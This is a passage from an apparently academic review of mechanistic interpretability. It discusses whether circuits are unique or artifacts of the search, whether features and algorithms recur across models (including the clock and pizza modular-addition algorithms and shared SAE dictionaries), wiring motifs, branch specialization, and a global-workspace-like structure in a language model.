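The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not a different search method or type of ablation. A stable method can also miss equally valid circuits. If a model has two interchangeable heads and the program always keeps the one in the earlier layer, it will return the same circuit every time, but this isn't evidence that the other head can't do the same job. If it instead keeps each head in half of the runs, a certified circuit will contain neither. Something similar probably explains the universal core's poor accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, because a core shared by all the circuits leaves out any route that only some of them use.

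### An artifact of the search or a class of circuits

One possible conclusion from these results is that a circuit is an artifact of the search. The disputed connections behave somewhat like the mesosomes Wimsatt discusses, which appeared or disappeared depending on how biologists prepared the sample. On this view, circuit diagrams reflect the search program's choices as well as the network's structure, and circuits cannot be the parts of a real level between weights and behavior.

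The artifact view is too strong for the copying circuits as a whole. Each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of connections, and removing any one of them from its model reduced accuracy to almost zero. The view is more convincing for the connections that appear in one run and not in the next. It may also be right for IOI, where different settings lead to opposite conclusions about the layers involved.

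Alternatively, the real unit may be a class of interchangeable circuits. Biologists use the word *degeneracy* when structurally different elements perform the same function, and Bayat Makou and colleagues apply the idea to circuits. A class can be part of a level of description, just as a glider in the Game of Life is a class of four arrangements of cells. For copying, the description would be "one group of heads marks what came before, and another uses the mark to find the word to copy". That description would leave out which optional connections a particular search kept.

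The differences between interchangeable circuits matter more than the numbering of neurons, though. Renumbering doesn't change what a network does under any input or intervention, but researchers have shown circuits to be interchangeable only under particular tests. Unlike a model with only one working circuit for a behavior, a model with two can still produce the behavior after losing either one, so a good description has to mention both.

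The copying experiments don't establish that one model contains several independent circuits for the same behavior. A search could find different circuits because it is unstable, because several small subgraphs are each sufficient, or because the model contains several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support the first two explanations and are merely consistent with the third. To test for independent pathways, researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together, as with the main and backup heads. In the existing ablations, removing one whole circuit leaves the model unable to copy, so there doesn't seem to be a second working circuit entirely outside it. Any alternative routes must share a part that the model needs for copying.

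Yavuz looked for alternative circuits within small groups of neurons. Three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters answered riddles that require two facts, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the first fact, such as who the main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For 17 of the 28 riddles in which the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

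This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single-author preprint and doesn't require separate mechanisms. Suppose each of eight neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four of them will reverse it, so there are 35 ways to split the eight into two groups that can each reverse it. If it starts at 7.5, all eight are needed, even though each neuron works the same way as before. This would also explain why Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model was unsure (13 of 15 riddles) than when it was confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

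The result of the uniqueness test therefore depends on how detailed the description is. For copying in the Pythia models, a description of the attention heads' roles passes reasonably well, but a list of exact connections fails. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, nobody has yet shown that the circuits found by different methods share even the same roles. Méloux and colleagues note that one can drop the uniqueness requirement and ask only that a circuit allow prediction and control, but meeting that standard doesn't make it *the* mechanism for the behavior.

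## Whether features and circuits recur across training runs and models

Developers often replace their models, and every training run produces new weights, so it matters whether a description of one network also applies to the next. The next network may differ in its random seed, size, architecture, training data or stage of training.

Different training runs or models could share a single feature, a circuit, the algorithm that a circuit carries out, or the geometry of a whole layer, meaning how the layer arranges its representations of many inputs relative to one another. Evidence that they share one of these is not evidence that they share the others. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) therefore splits the universality claim in two. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds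 that they follow common principles, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

### Curve detectors in four vision models

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different architectures. High-low frequency detectors respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other, and seem to help a network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The group also found a few such low-level features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet. They did not know whether features in general recur across models or only simple visual ones do.

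They also warned that two features can be highly correlated and still be different, such as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and 20 more show other furry animals, the fur detector is active on 120 and the dog detector on 100 of those. Their correlation is 0.90, but a photograph of a fur coat would activate only the fur detector. To rule out such cases, researchers would have to establish what the feature responds to in each network, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features over several layers.

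### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers have come closest to this standard with small networks that do arithmetic, where the mathematics of the task limits what the network could be doing. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their task was equivalent to using a clock with 59 hours instead of 12.

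Both algorithms in the title start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where p is the number of hours and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles of the two numbers with the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

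sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

It then gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 are at 300 and 90 degrees. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of the number 1.

The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which an attention head can do. The *pizza* algorithm manages without multiplication. It takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

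½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line it is. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This differs from the clock's score only by the factor at the front, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

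| Numbers | Right answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center. A single pizza therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are different. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of k. One trained network had circles with k = 3, 17 and 44. Two numbers that are 29 apart are almost opposite on the first circle, where the factor is 0.08, but the factors on the other two are 0.44 and 0.39. This network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles and 32.8% with only one left in place.

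That network had constant attention, meaning it always attended equally to both numbers. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the outputs from each of the network's circles, and the clock formula for about 75%. The clock formula fit a network with ordinary attention. Both networks answered every question correctly, so you couldn't tell them apart by their answers.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually between these two cases. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The boundary was sharp and moved toward stronger attention as the networks became wider. A small change in architecture can therefore change the algorithm, even when the task and training data stay the same and accuracy is perfect on both sides of the boundary.

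Many networks did neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met the group's criterion for placing numbers on circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the group left for later work. The criterion is strict and may exclude some networks that do use circles, because the method for separating circles can mix them together when two are equally large. Still, these results count against the idea that every network finds the textbook solution.

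### One algorithm with a choice of representations

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks called group composition. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two operations a and b, the network has to name the single operation ab that has the same effect as both together. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda propose that networks do this in three steps:

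1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices. Their product is ρ(ab), because the matrices combine in the same way as the operations.
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c and tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ changes nothing, so its matrix is the identity, whose diagonal entries have the largest possible sum. A set of matrices that multiply the same way the group's elements combine is called a representation, and each group has a fixed list of basic ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock's score. Each circle is one representation.

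The five-object group has several representations to choose from. The *sign* is a single number, 1 if an even number of swaps produces the reordering and −1 if an odd number does. The *standard* representation uses four-by-four matrices, and its score is the number of objects left in place minus 1. Multiplying the two gives another four-by-four representation. No wrong answer scores higher than the better of the two in this table:

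| How c differs from the right answer | Standard | Sign | Standard plus sign | Standard times sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Two objects swapped | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Three objects rotated | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard and sign scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the output, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. The multiplication in step 2 is harder to see, because ρ(ab) accounts for only 11% of the variance in the neurons that handle the standard representation. Most of the variance comes from terms that depend on a or b alone. But removing the ρ(ab) part raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, whereas removing the other parts left the loss unchanged.

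They then repeated a shorter analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used the three steps. The representations varied between networks. Across 50 seeds of the five-object task, networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and standard. Some learned others, some learned more than two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

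Networks learned the "standard" representation more often than "standard times sign", even though the latter is the same size and works better, separating right from wrong answers by 3 points instead of 2. They consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not learn the others strictly in order of size.

So the results support weak universality and count against strong universality. They also show that matching features by correlation can miss an algorithm that two networks share. A 59-hour clock has 29 different circles, which makes 3,654 possible sets of three. Two networks that both use the clock algorithm could easily have no circle in common, and their features would then be uncorrelated.

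Modular addition networks that use different circles can be doing the same thing with relabeled numbers. Multiplying every number by 17 turns a network that uses k = 1 into one that uses k = 17, and sums remain correct because 17a + 17b = 17(a + b). The sign and standard representations have different sizes, so no relabeling can turn one into the other. The group of permutations of five objects is therefore better evidence against strong universality than modular addition is.

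Whether the algorithm recurs also depends on how finely we describe it. Just before its last step, a pizza network has computed cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), multiplied by the distance factor. Apart from that factor, these are the entries of ρ(ab), so "turn the inputs into rotations, combine them and compare the result with each answer" describes both the clock and the pizza. We need a finer description, which treats them as two algorithms, to explain how the network combines the rotations or to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle.

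### Heads and latents in language models

Some of the best evidence for recurrence in language models concerns attention heads. Induction heads form in models of many sizes. Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that circuits for the indirect object task are consistent across Pythia models of different sizes. Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn an item into the next one in a series (such as Monday into Tuesday), in several families of models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite both of these findings.

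In these cases, the roles that components play recur. Models with different numbers of layers and heads cannot have identical wiring, so the findings are closer to weak universality than to strong. Researchers also find consistency more easily when they use one search method throughout. Mahale's circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small differed greatly between methods, even though the model was the same.

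Comparisons of whole models across seeds are rarer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models from the same training setup, using maps of how their parts respond to different tokens. The maps have very similar overall shapes, including a fin-shaped cluster of spacing tokens. But the researchers examined only the first model closely and could not explain the differences they saw in the others. They note that it is awkward to look for universality while also wanting a method that detects real differences between seeds.

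SAE latents are hard to compare across models because even SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different latents. How much they differ depends on the dictionary and the matching rule. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features between seeds for a dictionary of 512 but only 54.5% for one of 32,768, while *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched fewer than 4%. If two SAEs trained on the same model share half their latents, a 40% match between two different models could mean that the models are almost identical inside.

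Training one dictionary on several models avoids the matching step. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of about a billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent can have a different direction in each model while keeping the same place in the dictionary. The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83% for separate SAEs. Of the 128 latents most active in each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. A typical latent's activations had a correlation of 0.785 between models, and correlations were about 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched after training.

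Some of this agreement comes from the training procedure. Half the time, one randomly chosen model determined the latents for all four, and the rest of the time a vote across the four did. Each model's latents also had to help reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure directly rewards two of their three kinds of agreement, on which latents are active and on how strongly. It does not directly reward the third, agreement on what each latent means.

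They tested meaning by having a program describe latents and then checking each description against all four models. Scores for how well a description fitted the texts that activate a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models. But scores for whether changing the latent had the effect the description suggests correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Only 10.6% of the shared descriptions were clear enough for the main comparison, so the method is also far from covering the whole dictionary.

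The researchers conclude that a latent can have much the same meaning in several models while each model uses it partly in its own way. The difference in use matters because a feature defined as a variable in the computation is the same in two models only if it does the same job in both. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly recommends that studies comparing different SAEs of one model report how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, as well as how many point in similar directions.

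Ognev and colleagues also tested the dictionary by freezing it and training only an encoder and decoder for each new model. The frozen dictionary reconstructed the activations of Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no model in the original group, as well as Hunyuan's own SAE did. This is good evidence that the dictionary is not tailored to the four original models, although the procedure still trains the new encoder to select the same latents as the original models. Attaching a network with random weights would be a useful control, because SAEs can find describable latents for particular words even in such a network.

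### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The broadest claim about recurrence is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It concerns the geometry of whole layers. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the hypothesis is that models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even across different architectures and types of data, and may be converging on one shared representation of the world.

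To compare how a vision model and a language model represent the same items, researchers can give photographs to the first and their captions to the second. For each photograph, they list the ten others that the vision model places closest to it. They then list the ten captions that the language model places closest to that photograph's caption, and count how many belong to photographs on the first list. This count measures *local* agreement. *Global* measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), instead compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

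Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. The first reason is width. If two representations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions and nothing to do with each other, the total squared covariance between them over n inputs is not zero but, for standardized data, averages

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

The chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA) rises with the number of dimensions. The local measure's chance level is only k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of items, or about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 items. Depth can also raise the reported score by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 32 layers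 give 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph was paired with the wrong one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They then rescaled the real score s against τ, the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

The correction lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.2 if τ is 0.5. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend with size disappeared. For the local measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models also did not agree on how far apart neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other.

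The shuffling test compares the models with pairs that have no relationship, so it does not show that training produced the agreement. Even two untrained networks might place similar photographs near each other. This concern is weaker for photographs and captions, which have little in common except what they depict, and similarity between untrained networks doesn't explain why more capable models agree more.

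Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is definite enough to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that we must first decide which differences between representations to ignore. If we ignore every invertible linear change, almost any two representations count as the same when the layers have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. If we ignore only rotations and reflections, models with different widths and training goals could hardly ever match. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar geometry may be a spurious correlation unless we can establish what a representation is about, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

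Even perfect agreement in geometry would be weak evidence that two networks use the same circuit. A clock network and a pizza network with the same k place the numbers on the same circle, so every number has the same neighbors in both, but they add differently. Geometry can also differ when the method of addition is the same, since two clock networks with different values of k give a number different neighbors.

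### Natural abstractions

Features may recur because the structure of the world makes some descriptions more useful than others. For example, the pressure of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules. In AI alignment research, the *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the claim that many different learning systems will converge on summaries like this one. If so, features recur because they correspond to divisions that already exist in the data.

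Group composition is a small test of this idea. Mathematics fixes the list of basic representations, and according to Chughtai and colleagues, every network learned representations from that list. But different networks learned different ones, and not always the most efficient. The hypothesis therefore explains why networks draw from the same list better than it explains which representations each network learns. It also doesn't easily explain the clock and pizza algorithms, because the structure of the task was identical and which algorithm a network learned depended on the strength of attention.

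Some features of artificial networks, including curve detectors, also seem to exist in animal brains. Olah and colleagues suggested a much harder test of universality, in which researchers would find an unfamiliar feature in artificial networks, predict that brains contain it, and then look for it there. Finding it would be very strong evidence. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate for such a feature.

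### From recurrence to a level

Arranged by what differs between the networks, the evidence looks like this. A dash means that none of these studies makes a direct comparison.

| What differs | Features | Circuits and algorithms | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Group representations vary | The three-step algorithm recurs | Four small language models have similar overall maps |
| Stage of training | The sign representation comes first, but the order of the others varies | Induction heads form early, and some later take on other roles | – |
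| Size | – | Similar heads do copying and name-finding in Pythia models | Neighbors agree more in more capable models |
| Architecture | Curve detectors recur in four vision models; four language models can share a dictionary | Clock or pizza, depending on attention | Vision and language models agree on neighbors but not on distances |
| Training data | A few simple visual features recur | – | – |

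Roles and algorithms recur more reliably than the particular features that carry them out. The training data row has the fewest entries. This gap is serious because most networks that researchers compare were trained on similar data.

To get from this evidence to a genuine level of description, we need an argument such as:

1. Networks with different weights contain the same kinds of features and circuits.
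2. The method of comparison and the shared data do not explain this agreement.
3. If a description applies to networks with different weights, it does not depend on the details of the weights.
4. Therefore, features and circuits form a level of their own.

The first premise is true only if the weights differ by more than the numbering of the neurons. A fine-tuned model is also not independent of the model it came from. Ognev and colleagues' dictionary works as well for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as that model's own SAE does, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned from a model already in the group, so the result for Hunyuan-1.8B is more informative. Among the controlled cases, networks with different seeds meet the condition best, and only the weak form of the premise holds for them.

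Problems with the comparison method affect the second premise most for dictionaries and geometry. They matter less for the arithmetic networks, where researchers wrote down formulas for the outputs and tested them with ablations. Shared data is harder to rule out as a cause of recurrence, because two networks that learn from similar text will both respond to common words and phrases, whatever goes on between input and output. Zhong and colleagues' experiments show that identical data can lead to different algorithms, so when an algorithm does recur, the architecture or the training method may be part of the reason.

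The third premise is plausible for what recurs. If 50 networks with unrelated weights all compose operations in the same three steps, then many details of the weights make no difference to that description. The screening-off test requires this kind of independence, which holds for the three steps but not for the choice of representation. Someone who wants to predict the effect of ablating the sign representation needs to know whether a particular network has one.

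Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion would not apply only to features and circuits, because other descriptions recur too. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count universal behavior as one of five signs that such a theory is emerging. Their examples include simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size. The theory they expect would mainly describe coarse statistics of the training process. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. In their account, universal behavior helps identify which phenomena need explaining. It doesn't settle whether the explanation should be in terms of features, circuits or something much coarser.

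### If universality fails

Olah and colleagues thought that the study of circuits could continue if universality were false, but not if their claims about features and circuits were false. They compared the situation to a world in which every species had cells with completely different parts. Biologists could still study cells, but they would probably concentrate on a few important species. If universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would likewise have to focus on a few models that matter to society, and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every new model. Olah and colleagues thought the truth might lie in between, with some lessons carrying over between models and others not.

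This reasoning seems right, because a level of description can exist in a single system. Gliders would be just as useful for describing a Game of Life grid if no other grid existed, and a circuit that formed in only one network could pass the compression, intervention and screening-off tests in that network. Recurrence determines how widely a vocabulary applies and helps rule out artifacts.

If features and circuits were specific to one network, though, researchers would have to start over with each new model. The arithmetic networks suggest that some of the work can be reused. A researcher who knows the three-step algorithm and the list of representations can check which of those representations a new network has learned. This takes far less work than discovering the algorithm, but the researcher still has to look inside each network.

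## Motifs and structures larger than circuits

The three-step algorithm saves researchers work because many circuits follow it with different parts. The motifs that Olah and colleagues described could also save work within a single network, where many circuits can be instances of one pattern. In 2023, Olah distinguished these small, repeating patterns from "structural phenomena", large-scale properties of the network such as a tendency for similar features to gather in one part of a layer.

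### The motifs of *Zoom In*

The circuits of the curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, a motif called equivariance. If we rotate an image, the response moves from one detector in the family to the next. Suppose that ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones, each through a five-by-five grid of weights. The 100 grids contain 2,500 weights. If, apart from a rotation, each grid depends only on the angle between its two detectors, then ten grids with 250 weights in total are enough to describe them all. A full description needs more than 250, because the copies are inexact and it has to include the corrections.

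A second motif, "unioning over cases", comes from a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers of InceptionV1. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. It then merges them in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Instead, its detectors for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. Some connections bypass the two pathways, so the motif doesn't describe the whole circuit.

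The third motif is superposition, as when the layer after a car detector spreads its signal over dog neurons. Unlike the other two motifs, which concern how a network computes one feature from others, superposition concerns how features share neurons. It was also unclear which patterns belonged in the category. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) lists equivariance as a structural phenomenon. Olah and colleagues reported seeing the same patterns "over and over" in several models but did not count them.

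### What a wiring pattern can explain

The idea of motifs comes from systems biology. In 2002, Ron Milo, Uri Alon and colleagues defined network motifs as patterns of connection that occur much more often in a real network than in comparable randomized ones. Their best-known example is the feed-forward loop, in which gene X regulates genes Y and Z, and Y also regulates Z. X affects Z both directly and, more slowly, through Y.

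Suppose that Y begins to affect Z only once X has been on for five minutes without a break, and stops five minutes after X turns off. What Z does depends on how it combines the two signals:

| Rule for Z | X is on for 2 minutes | X is on for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Z needs both X and Y | Z stays off | Z is on from minute 5 to minute 20 |
| Z needs X, but Y blocks it | Z is on for 2 minutes | Z is on for the first 5 minutes |
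| Either X or Y is enough | Z is on for 2 minutes | Z is on for 25 minutes |

Of three loops with the same wiring, one ignores short signals, another turns a long signal into a short pulse, and the third stays on after a long signal ends.

Philosophers and biologists disagree about how much such wiring explains. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, use network motifs to argue that scientists can leave out a mechanism's specifics and explain, with tools such as graph theory, how anything with a given pattern of connections will behave. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, think that some such explanations are not mechanistic in the standard sense, because they explain how systems are organized in general without describing a specific mechanism.

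Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, tested whether the bi-fan, a motif in which two genes both regulate the same two others, has a characteristic behavior. They simulated five variants, using evidence from baker's yeast, and found none. The same motif could even behave in opposite ways under different settings. Shellman, Burant and Schnell (2013), in *Network motifs provide signatures that characterize metabolism*, found evidence in favor of motifs. They compared the metabolic networks of 21 species and found that a motif's frequency relates to biochemical function. But this is a statistical association across whole networks, so it doesn't show what a single instance of a motif does.

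Both sides could be right if we define the motif carefully, because a motif explains behavior only if it includes the details that make a difference. For example, "Z needs both X and Y, and Y is slow" explains why Z ignores short signals, whatever molecules are involved. In Woodward's terms, the identity of the molecules is conditionally irrelevant, but the rule for combining signals isn't.

In neural networks, those details include the sizes of the weights. A simplified version of the dog-head circuit shows why. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place in an image, and let k be the strength of the inhibition:

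left = max(0, l − kr)

right = max(0, r − kl)

head = left + right

| k | Only l is 1 | Only r is 1 | Both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With weak inhibition, the circuit roughly adds up the evidence. With inhibition at 0.5 it computes "left or right", and at 1 it computes XOR. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. The connections and their signs are the same in all three cases, so researchers can't tell what a circuit does just by searching a network's wiring for known shapes. They also have to examine the weights, which reduces how much work motifs can save.

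### Branches, families and clusters

Researchers have measured branch specialization fairly directly. Some vision networks split a layer into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet, for example, had two branches in its first layers so that it could run on two graphics processors. After training, the branches had specialized, with black-and-white edge and stripe detectors in one and color detectors in the other. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, use other two-branch architectures, or train on photographs of scenes.

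Voss and colleagues found that features of the same kind cluster in particular branches of InceptionV1. In the layer mixed3a, all nine detectors that distinguish color from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If features were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be below (32/256)⁹, or about 7 in a billion. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of 480 neurons, which is even less likely. The researchers calculated these odds after noticing the patterns while browsing neurons, so the odds overstate the evidence, but chance remains an implausible explanation. The mixed3b branch takes input from a larger window of the image than the layer's other branches, which might favor curves. However, the corresponding branch in mixed3a has an equally large window and contains no curve detectors.

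Branches seem to reveal an organization that also exists in unbranched layers. Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two layers of an unbranched part of InceptionV1, ignored their signs, and looked for the main differences in which neurons connect to which. The largest difference separated color from black and white, and the second appeared to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. This suggested that a network with more than two branches would also sort features by fineness, as a small network with four branches did. The pattern was much harder to see in AlexNet's later layers. None of these experiments tested what a branch contributes to behavior.

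Features can also form families whose members differ along one or more variables, as curve detectors differ in orientation. Olah hopes that families will make large models manageable, just as a database with many entries is easy to understand if its entries follow a scheme. He cites language-model neurons that respond to "token X in language Y". A complete family covering 1,000 tokens in ten languages would have 10,000 members, but we could use two variables to describe what they all respond to. The evidence so far consists mostly of examples, and we don't know what share of a language model's features belong to families.

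In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li, Eric Michaud and colleagues looked for structure among SAE features at three scales. At the smallest scale, they found groups of four directions that form parallelograms, like "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". At the middle scale, features that are active in the same texts also tend to have similar directions, so features for mathematics and code form a cluster. At the largest scale, the cloud of features is stretched much further in some directions than in others. These measurements show where features lie, but not how the model uses them. Clusters might be more reproducible than single latents, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy much the same region in every run.

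### A workspace in the middle layers

The most detailed evidence for a large structure in a language model comes from Anthropic. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, many specialized processes in the brain work separately but share a small "workspace" whose contents are available to all of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with representations that the model could put into words if asked.

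To find these, they measured how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The averaging is meant to separate what the model is generally disposed to output from what a particular context makes it output. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The "J-space" contains every activation that is a sum of positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

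The J-space has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Around 25 of its directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations. The number of separate ideas present at once is smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. MLP blocks amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

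The researchers intervened on the J-space to test what it affects. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when continuing it. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position hardly affected tasks such as sentiment classification. At its strongest, the same ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions that require two steps of reasoning.

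Another experiment tests screening off almost directly. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part, with 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change which item it named. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their normal values, the rate fell to zero. Once those coordinates are fixed, the rest of the concept's representation makes no difference to what the model reports. The Spanish example shows that this isn't true of everything the model does.

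The method selects directions by their effect on output, which builds in some connection with verbal reports but not with two-step reasoning. It can detect only concepts that fit into one token, and it might fail in early layers. To check for failure in early layers, the researchers gave the model blends of two country names and tracked its activations without using J-space directions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they jumped to one country or the other, so something does change at that depth. The main results all come from Claude models, although *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, describes a small reproduction on an open model.

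In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary invited by Anthropic, Dehaene and Naccache compare the result with the theory of the brain's workspace that they helped to develop. They call the finding a landmark but point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same neurons that carry everything else. It is therefore a different type of structure from a branch, and sorting neurons into regions, as Voss and colleagues did, could not have revealed it.

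### Choosing a scale by analogy with physics

Researchers have proposed structures of many sizes, usually choosing the size by judgment. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principled way to choose, based on renormalization. Renormalization is a family of methods in physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one that still predicts the same large-scale measurements.

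A long chain of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, is a standard example. If only neighbors influence each other and the correlation between neighbors is 0.8, the correlation between magnets r steps apart is 0.8ʳ. Averaging over the possible states of every second magnet leaves a chain of the same type, with a correlation of 0.8², or 0.64, between new neighbors. Repeating the step gives 0.41. Each step halves the number of magnets but leaves the correlation between any two surviving magnets unchanged.

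In a neural network, the parts to average over could be tokens, weights, activations or features of the data. The researcher chooses a measurement, such as performance on a task, that must stay the same within an agreed margin of error. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that measurement, and a limit on the effect of everything it leaves out. Ideally, researchers could prove that changing only the discarded features cannot alter the measurement by more than some small amount ε. This would be a stronger form of screening off because it would cover rare and extreme cases as well as typical ones.

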